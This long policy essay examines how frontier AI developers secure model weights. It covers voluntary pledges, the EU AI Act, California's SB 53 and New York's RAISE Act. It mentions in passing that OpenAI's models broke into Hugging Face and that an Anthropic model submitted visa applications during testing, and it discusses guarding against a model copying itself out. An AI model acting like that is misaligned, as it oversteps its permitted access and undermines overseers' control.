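The Accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that each company should establish:

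1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into systems or get into them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
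4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the other three layers, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The second layer addresses a real weakness. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse didn't run on the platforms its contractors used. A team whose only job was to check that such controls were on might have noticed much sooner.

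The Accord is weaker on theft. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers covers protecting model weights or specifies a RAND level or any other security standard. In this respect the Accord falls short of what the companies promised in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are also absent from the Accord, although both hold other developers' weights in their data centres.

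The Accord originally had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
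| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are more useful for catching a company that does nothing than one that does the work badly. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company also has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. According to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), nobody had fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls should monitor.

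Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and could gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is still a good one. An AI company can satisfy the Accord with an evaluator it picks and pays, whereas a financial auditor needs a licence and can lose it. Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for embedded evaluators before the deadlines and could perhaps count them as their auditors without changing anything.

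The most specific promises on security may be in a document that the public can't read. In August 2026 the White House went over a voluntary framework for reviewing new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would submit models for a 30-day review. During that time the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the companies' own employees would have limited access. This would protect a model shortly before its release, when theft matters most. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can't check whether companies have kept promises that were never published, although secrecy makes sense for details that would help a thief.

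### How companies scored on the 2023 pledge

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of any of these pledges. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 statements, such as "the company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it." They then searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 for supporting evidence, and gave a company one point for each statement it could support. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and statement and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

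Three of the 30 statements concern weight security: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access.

| Company | All 30 statements | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 17% |

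Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible. The 16 companies could get up to three points each, or 48 in total. Eleven got none and three got two each. An average of 22.9% would require the other two to have five points between them, so one of them would need all three, and no company got all three. An average of 17% leaves two points between them, so each got one point, or 33%.

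Companies did worst on weight security out of the eight areas. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. The other 15 companies may have had one too, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, and the signatories hadn't promised to publish this information. Some of them also barely develop their own models, so they had few weights to guard. But for each of the three statements, at least one company published evidence, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping thieves.

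The study measured whether a company had documented a defence but did not test the defence, so a high score does not prove good security either. Anthropic got the point for its insider programme, yet it admitted in February 2026 that it could not stop sophisticated insiders.

The overall average of 53% may be a little too high. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made sound and images, partly because those without models that produce either got the points automatically. They averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored nothing.

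It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The original signatories' two extra months to act hardly explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues think those companies' practices already fitted the pledge better. If so, a company's signature is better evidence of its existing habits than of the pledge's effect.

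By the end of 2024, only two of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shown that they shared non-public information with the government. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies have since agreed to let the government evaluate early versions of their models. Two of the three signed the pledge, so the count has probably risen to four.

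### After Seoul

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework by a deadline. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, all from Seoul signatories. The median score was 18%, so many companies kept the promise to publish but published little of substance. Eight other signatories, including Z.ai and MiniMax, had no framework in that comparison. xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit and didn't finish its framework until August.

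Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety information only later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, *Time* reported. Google replied that it was keeping them. Both positions are possible because the signatories promised to be open about safety but didn't specify how soon after a release they had to publish the information.

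The promise to hold back a dangerous model has also become weaker in practice. Anthropic signed it in 2024, but since February 2026 its own policy has made its promises to delay depend mostly on what competitors do. This is in tension with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for careless competitors. But it may not be a formal breach, since each company sets its own thresholds, judges for itself when a model has crossed them, and can move a threshold to avoid breaking the promise.

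### What makes a company keep its word

The usual penalty for breaking a pledge is embarrassment, which works only if outsiders can compare the promise with the conduct. They could make that comparison after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, largely because OpenAI had published a "critical" threshold at which it pledged to pause development. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI didn't confirm this, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Nobody outside the company could have made a similar comparison for its protection against theft.

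Employees can see security problems that outsiders can't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2023 memo to the company's board that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or research secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI says that raising the concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Whoever is right, the dispute probably discouraged colleagues from complaining.

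Staff are harder to ignore when many of them act together. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a copy of the signatures saved by akrolsmir (2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, and many of these evidently thought it risky to give their names. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay to its next model in a post called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The similar title suggests that management had heard its staff, but it doesn't show that the staff caused the delay.

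Customers could achieve more, because they can put a promise into a contract and sue if the company breaks it. A government could likewise buy only from developers that pass a security test. Smaller developers already worry about how such tests affect buyers. Fortune reported that companies with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them to the government's voluntary review, and some feared that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have official approval.

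A company that sells shares to the public can also be liable for misleading investors, which discourages false promises and gives it a reason to disclose its weaknesses, as Anthropic did when it mentioned fake job applicants in its stock-market filing. Disclosing a risk in this way doesn't oblige the company to reduce it.

American consumer-protection law can make a voluntary statement enforceable. A company doesn't have to promise good security, but if it does so falsely, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it for deceiving its customers. In 2020 the video-call company Zoom settled an FTC case alleging that it had advertised end-to-end encryption while providing weaker protection. The settlement required a full security programme with regular outside assessments. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that falsely told customers it met SL3, but it would be hard to apply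 to a promise of "appropriate" security, which almost any company can claim to have kept. Companies therefore have a reason to make as few precise promises as possible.

The FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force took its first action in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

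Companies have reason to take this seriously, because the government has already used harsher methods. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. Anthropic strengthened the models' security with the government's help before it could offer them again (Fortune, 2026). Of the pressures in this list, this one has the clearest record of changing a company's security. But it depended on officials deciding to act in a particular case, and competitors couldn't tell from it exactly how much security officials would require.

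### When competitors agree to be careful

A company that fears falling behind would like its competitors to accept the same burdens at the same time, but arranging this is risky because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and antitrust lawyers watch meetings of that kind closely.

The antitrust risk depends on what developers agree to do. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. An agreement that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights would probably be easy to defend too, since it hardly affects what customers can buy. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it limits supply, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the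 US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

The security standards for the most capable models fall between these cases. SL4 consists of locks and procedures, but a promise not to release a model like Alder until its developer reaches SL4 could delay the release for a long time.

Eleven days before the Accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

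The subscribers would have to prove an actual agreement, and similar public statements aren't enough by themselves. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers cautious about what executives discuss. Clearer official guidance might fix this. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal minimum would avoid most of the problem, since companies don't need an agreement to follow the same law.

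### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try out safeguards before they become compulsory. Nobody knew in 2023 what a good safety framework looked like, and a law written then might have required the wrong things for years. Companies have since written frameworks, outsiders have criticised them, and some American states now require large developers to publish one. Several pledges also anticipate law. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and the Accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

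The opposing argument is that a pledge lets a government look active while it puts off legislation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing of the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Less than four weeks earlier, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws had called the summer's hacking incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

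American experience since 2023 fits both arguments. State legislators drew on the companies' voluntary frameworks when writing laws, while the federal government followed one set of promises with another. A pledge can show legislators what to require without making them want to require it. It may even make them less willing, because someone already seems to be dealing with the problem.

A pledge is more likely to help if outsiders can learn something from it. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, aimed at the companies they suit, with public evidence of what each company did, such as a report six months after signing. The Accord's deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when the White House set up no way to monitor the promises. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee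 AI safety, which could do some of this monitoring. Legislators would also have evidence about which controls work if the companies published their auditors' findings, but they would learn little from the auditors' names alone.

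## Laws that require security, and their penalties

A company that breaks a law can lose money or access to a market. Three laws deal directly with how frontier developers protect their model weights: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the AI Act requires companies to protect their weights to some standard. The American laws require large developers to publish their security practices and follow them.

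### Europe's duty to protect the weights

The AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their hardware "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

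The Act doesn't define "adequate". In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how a developer can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

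The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, compared that chapter with the policies of individual developers. The chapter's sixth commitment requires protection throughout a model's life, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised release remain acceptable. A signatory first writes a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and anyone else the company should expect to attack, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

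The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal. Among other things, the company should:

- keep a register of every copy of the weights, and encrypt them in storage and in transit
- let only approved people and software reach the weights, and review their access at least every six months
- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights
- guard against a model copying itself out
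- have outsiders review its security and test it with simulated attacks.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Most of the list resembles RAND's SL2, with some parts of SL3, but the Code doesn't require any RAND level. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, gives the example of requiring SL3 before a company develops a model that succeeds half the time on hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR says that pairing SL3 with this capability is its own suggestion.

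Under the EU AI Act, a company can't wait until release to secure a model's weights, because Commission guidelines quoted in METR's template say that a model's life begins with its main pretraining run. The duty therefore covers the months when a theft would give the thief the longest lead. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it might not apply to a developer that uses a model only for its own research.

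The Code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so the exemption could cover many models within a year of their release. The exemption is harder to apply when models have uneven abilities. A downloadable model might be better than Alder at writing software but much worse at virology. If Alder's developer relied on the software comparison, it could stop securing Alder even though Alder's virology ability is dangerous. The exemption is in the Code, not the Act, so the Commission could still insist on adequate protection.

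The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine developers followed a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to make those models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but not these duties.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model in the EU. For a company with many European customers, losing that market could cost more than the fine.

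### California's and New York's duty to publish

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply if the developer of such a model had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any significant change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may leave out details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

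*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The disclosures should also help legislators write better rules later. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

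New York originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended RAISE Act uses California's thresholds and drops the ban, but it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives companies less time than California does to report an incident.

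| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models offered in the EU, normally above 10^25 calculations | Models above 10^26; main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Weight security | Adequate protection | Publish practices and follow them | Publish practices and follow them |
| Incident reports | Theft of weights within 5 days, under the Code | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
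| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with the new office overseeing developers |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Starts | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The fine alone would not justify an expensive security programme, but a violation would also be embarrassing and might help someone suing the company.

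### One developer at SL3

Suppose Alder's developer is at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and has annual sales of $20 billion. All three laws apply to it.

In California, the company complies if it accurately describes its SL3 practices and keeps to them. It would also comply at SL1 if it described its weaker practices honestly, because the law sets no minimum. If it claimed to be at SL4, it could face a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.005% of its sales. New York's law would treat it similarly. Under these laws, as with voluntary promises, a company benefits from promising little. But it still has to say something about weight security, and customers and journalists can compare its framework with its competitors'.

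In Europe, the company also has to show that SL3 is good enough for Alder. If its security goal covers only criminals and insiders, SL3 should meet it. But the Commission could object that the goal should also cover foreign intelligence services, because they are an obvious threat to a model that can help make a virus. SL3 would then fall short, and the fine could reach $600 million.

If the Commission took that view and demanded protection against states, it could put every leading developer in breach at once, because none is known to be above SL3. The Commission would probably accept SL3 for a time in return for a plan to improve, but it could also decide that SL3 is adequate and ask for nothing more. The European duty can become stricter as security improves, if officials are willing to tighten it.

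The laws differ even more if a foreign state then steals Alder. A signatory of the European Code has to report the theft within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would not have to report the theft until someone used the stolen copy to hurt people, and by then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the theft. If California required companies to report any theft of weights, it would learn of the theft sooner, with almost no burden on an honest company.

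None of these laws has much of an enforcement record yet. Enforcement has not started in New York, and as of early December 2026 the Commission had had the power to fine developers for only four months. Ziosi and colleagues describe California as still making basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports.

Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on how it worded its own framework, as an early complaint shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. When a law requires a company to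 follow rules it wrote itself, vague rules benefit the company because they commit it to little and make a breach hard to prove.

### Congress and the state laws

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress overrides the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though Democrats will control both chambers from January.

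In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have put companies under a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law helps only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. So far, the states' rules on weight security differ little, since New York rewrote its bill to resemble California's. A company operating in both states could write one framework and use the shorter reporting deadline.

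Newer bills leave the states free to go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department:

| Bill | Who tests the models | How the rules would bind |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
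| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and anyone could probably download a model as capable as today's best long before then.

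Testing what a model can do doesn't show whether a thief could copy it. A regulator that checked only the models could therefore approve Alder for release without noticing that any engineer could steal the weights.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles technology, has also published principles that call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Democrats' control of the Senate should give these ideas a better chance of a vote, but a president who opposes regulation could veto any resulting bill.

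### Four plans from late 2026

Four other plans, two from developers' leaders and two aimed at public agencies, differ mainly in who would decide how much security is enough.

| Plan | What it would require on security | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| US hazard scale, November | Government safeguards for each level of danger, including protection from theft | Federal examiners inside the companies |
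| OpenAI, October | Everyone who builds, hosts, deploys or uses AI secures the systems they control | Public institutions test models, with support from independent assessors |
| Amodei, November | No separate principle on security | Auditors and embedded evaluators |
| AISI, October | Voluntary best practice | Nobody with the power to compel |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026, no named author) makes the most direct attempt to create a legal security level. It proposes a **hazard scale** that borrows from the US government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together decide how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. Within six months, they would publish the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks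 and loss of control.

Examiners based inside the companies would have full access to buildings and models and test whether safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. If the agencies assigned Alder a level that required SL4, its developer could not comply just by accurately describing its SL3 practices. The government would also decide whether Alder had crossed a threshold, so the developer could no longer avoid paying for stronger security by deciding that Alder hadn't.

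The plan is less clear about what happens when a company fails to meet the requirements. Its section on consequences covers AI for military and intelligence missions, where a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil penalties. It doesn't specify who could stop an ordinary commercial release. An examiner who found Alder's weights badly protected might therefore have no more power than METR's staff have at Anthropic.

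**OpenAI's plan**, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, spreads the duty more widely. It calls on governments to require security from developers, from the companies that host and deploy models, and from users. Hosts are important to cover because weights often run in other companies' data centres, and users because criminals have already abused an AI service for weeks with a business's stolen key. OpenAI cites its own breach of Hugging Face in support, and argues that AI gives defenders an advantage for only a brief period.

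How demanding this duty would be depends on what counts as "secure". In June, OpenAI proposed a national framework based on the state safety laws, with a central role for a stronger CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. If the security duty followed the same model, it could become another duty to publish.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents **five principles** as an early outline for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. None of the five is specifically about security, though an auditor or embedded evaluator could examine a company's defences against theft. This is surprising because Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If American companies slowed down without better security, a state that stole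 their best model could use the extra time to catch up or overtake them.

Anthropic has also reportedly shown lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose an imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) called the bill autocratic and said it let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. For security, the word "imminent" is the bigger problem, because poor protection of Alder's weights might not look like an imminent danger until somebody stole them, and an order issued then could not bring them back.

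**The British plan** relies on persuasion. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to make them compulsory. Such practices can still gain legal force if a standards body adopts them, a government requires them in its contracts, or a court treats them as evidence of what a careful company would do.

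Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. If it pressed them on weak security, they could stop cooperating. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs, listed ten gaps in the country's protection in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to stop dangerous ones, and the need for stronger safeguards before a company releases something it can't take back.

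### Should a law name a security level?

None of the three laws specifies a security level such as SL3. Specifying one would make the law clearer and prevent companies from complying by accurately describing weak security. One argument against doing so is that the technology changes quickly. A law passed in mid-2024 would have had to either omit confidential computing for AI chips or require it before companies could properly install it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the general dilemma that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait.

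Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train an equally capable model every eight months. If that continued, developers could match a model that took 10^26 calculations in January 2026 with a tenth as many by about March 2028. The new model would fall well below the American thresholds, though losing it would be just as dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to review its definitions every year, but legislators would still have to make any changes.

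A law can avoid much of this by naming the attackers a company must stop and leaving an agency to update the list of measures. The European Code is already close to this. Some requirements would almost never need updating, such as a rule that no employee should be able to copy the weights alone, whatever chips the company uses. A law might reasonably fix a handful of rules like this and leave the rest to regulators.

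Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, and whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria for judging a model safe. The first question is a less serious problem for weight security, since an inspector can find out how many people can copy a file, but the second applies fully because people still have to decide whether a model like Alder needs SL3 or SL4.

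**Smaller firms** might struggle to afford a fixed standard. California spares them by applying its main duties only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. But a start-up's model could be as dangerous as Alder, and the start-up's low revenue wouldn't deter a thief. A hazard scale would be better targeted, since it would burden a small firm only if it built something dangerous. Such a firm would usually have spent a great deal on training already, and might rent secure facilities instead of building them. If it couldn't afford to protect a model that could start an epidemic, exempting it would shift the risk to everyone else.

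Requiring a security level by law could also worsen the checklist problem that RAND's critics describe, because a company that met the standard would have a good excuse when something went wrong. The remedy is for the standard to require regular attack tests, like those RAND proposes for SL3. These tests need competent testers whom the company can't easily replace with friendlier ones. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves.

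Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call capture. Few people understand frontier security, and these companies employ many of them. *Trust but Verify* discloses that, of the people who wrote or advised on it, one has since gone to work for Anthropic and another for OpenAI. Their moves don't discredit their work, but they show how easily people who advise governments can end up working for the companies that governments regulate.

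Regulatory capture could produce a rule so expensive that only the leading companies could follow it, or one so weak that they already met it. A weak rule looks like the greater danger for weight security. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so a law requiring SL4 for the most dangerous models would force costly changes on them first. Neither company asks for such a law in its late-2026 plan. To avoid capture, a government could draw on the companies' expertise when choosing security measures but decide for itself which attackers those measures must stop.

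## Whether leading states have a duty to prevent misuse elsewhere

Most of the people whom a model like Alder could harm live outside its developer's home state. They can't vote for stricter laws there, and none of the main laws on weight security sets out what the home state owes them. The argument that it owes them something runs as follows:

1. A leading state hosts an activity, the building and running of frontier models, that can seriously harm people in other states.
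2. It can foresee that harm.
3. It can reduce the harm at reasonable cost.
4. A state in this position must take reasonable steps to reduce the harm.
5. Leading states must therefore take reasonable steps to prevent the misuse of their developers' models abroad.

The fourth step is the duty of due diligence. It concerns how hard a state tried to prevent harm, so a state can meet the duty even if the harm happens.

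### Harm that crosses a border

The classic precedent for holding a state to account for harm abroad is the *Trail smelter case* (1941), in which fumes from a Canadian company's smelter had damaged property in the United States. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records that the arbitrators awarded $78,000 for the damage between 1932 and 1937. They also ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. They held Canada responsible for the smelter even though a private company ran it.

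The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later drafted general rules for dangerous activities. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. An epidemic would be disastrous enough for the rules to cover an activity that was unlikely to cause one.

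But the articles apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". In the Commission's example, a stockpile of weapons falls within the articles because it might explode by accident, but not because someone might use the weapons in a war. By the same reasoning, the articles would cover a virus that escaped from a laboratory but probably not Alder's advice to the people who made it. The Commission chose this limit to keep its task manageable, so states may still have a duty to prevent misuse, but the articles are a weak basis for one, even though they are the most detailed text on prevention.

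Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that the duty extends to some non-physical harms, and Costa Rica has taken the same view of harm done through computer networks. This helps with stolen data but less with Alder, where the harm is an epidemic and so is already as physical as fumes. The difficulty with Alder is that somebody has to decide to start the epidemic.

An older arbitration dealt with that difficulty. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederate navy used against Northern merchant ships. In 1872 a tribunal held Britain responsible for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other ships, and ordered it to pay $15.5 million. Britain had argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal objected that a neutral state must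 amend its laws when they are insufficient. On that reasoning, the US government couldn't excuse poor security at Alder's developer on the grounds that Congress had never required anything better. The precedent is limited, however, because it concerned neutrality in war and the two governments had agreed beforehand on special rules for the arbitration.

### What a state has to know

The argument also assumes that a state can foresee the harm. In the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949), two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and nobody could prove who laid them. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) explains why the judges still found Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5. The judges inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, because it kept a close watch on the channel and a normal lookout on the coast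 would have seen them being laid. Albania gave no warning in the two hours between a lookout's report of the British ships and the first explosion, and 45 officers and sailors died. The Court held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

Knowledge of a minefield is much more specific than knowledge that some of a model's users may be dangerous, but other rules require less knowledge. The International Law Commission asks what a properly informed observer would have known, and expects states to keep looking for activities that carry a serious risk. A state therefore can't escape the duty by declining to test models.

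Developers of frontier models are often the ones who warn of their risks. Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk* describes a letter in which the campaign group PauseAI told Australia's attorney-general that OpenAI's own tests had revealed a risk of misuse. The group also accused OpenAI of recklessly aiding potential crimes, which would be much harder to prove than foreseeability. It gave the company some credit for its openness and asked about competitors that publish nothing. If the duty to prevent misuse depended on actual knowledge, those competitors and their governments would be better off staying silent. A standard based on what they should have known reduces that advantage.

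Human rights law can be stricter about what a state must know. In cases about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to a particular person's life. The danger from Alder might not meet that test until the group had made its virus. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that uncertain evidence should be enough when the threat is to society at large. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Their argument is about human extinction, but it also applies to an engineered epidemic. It applies less well to ordinary hacking, because governments can learn from one incident before the next.

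### What counts as reasonable

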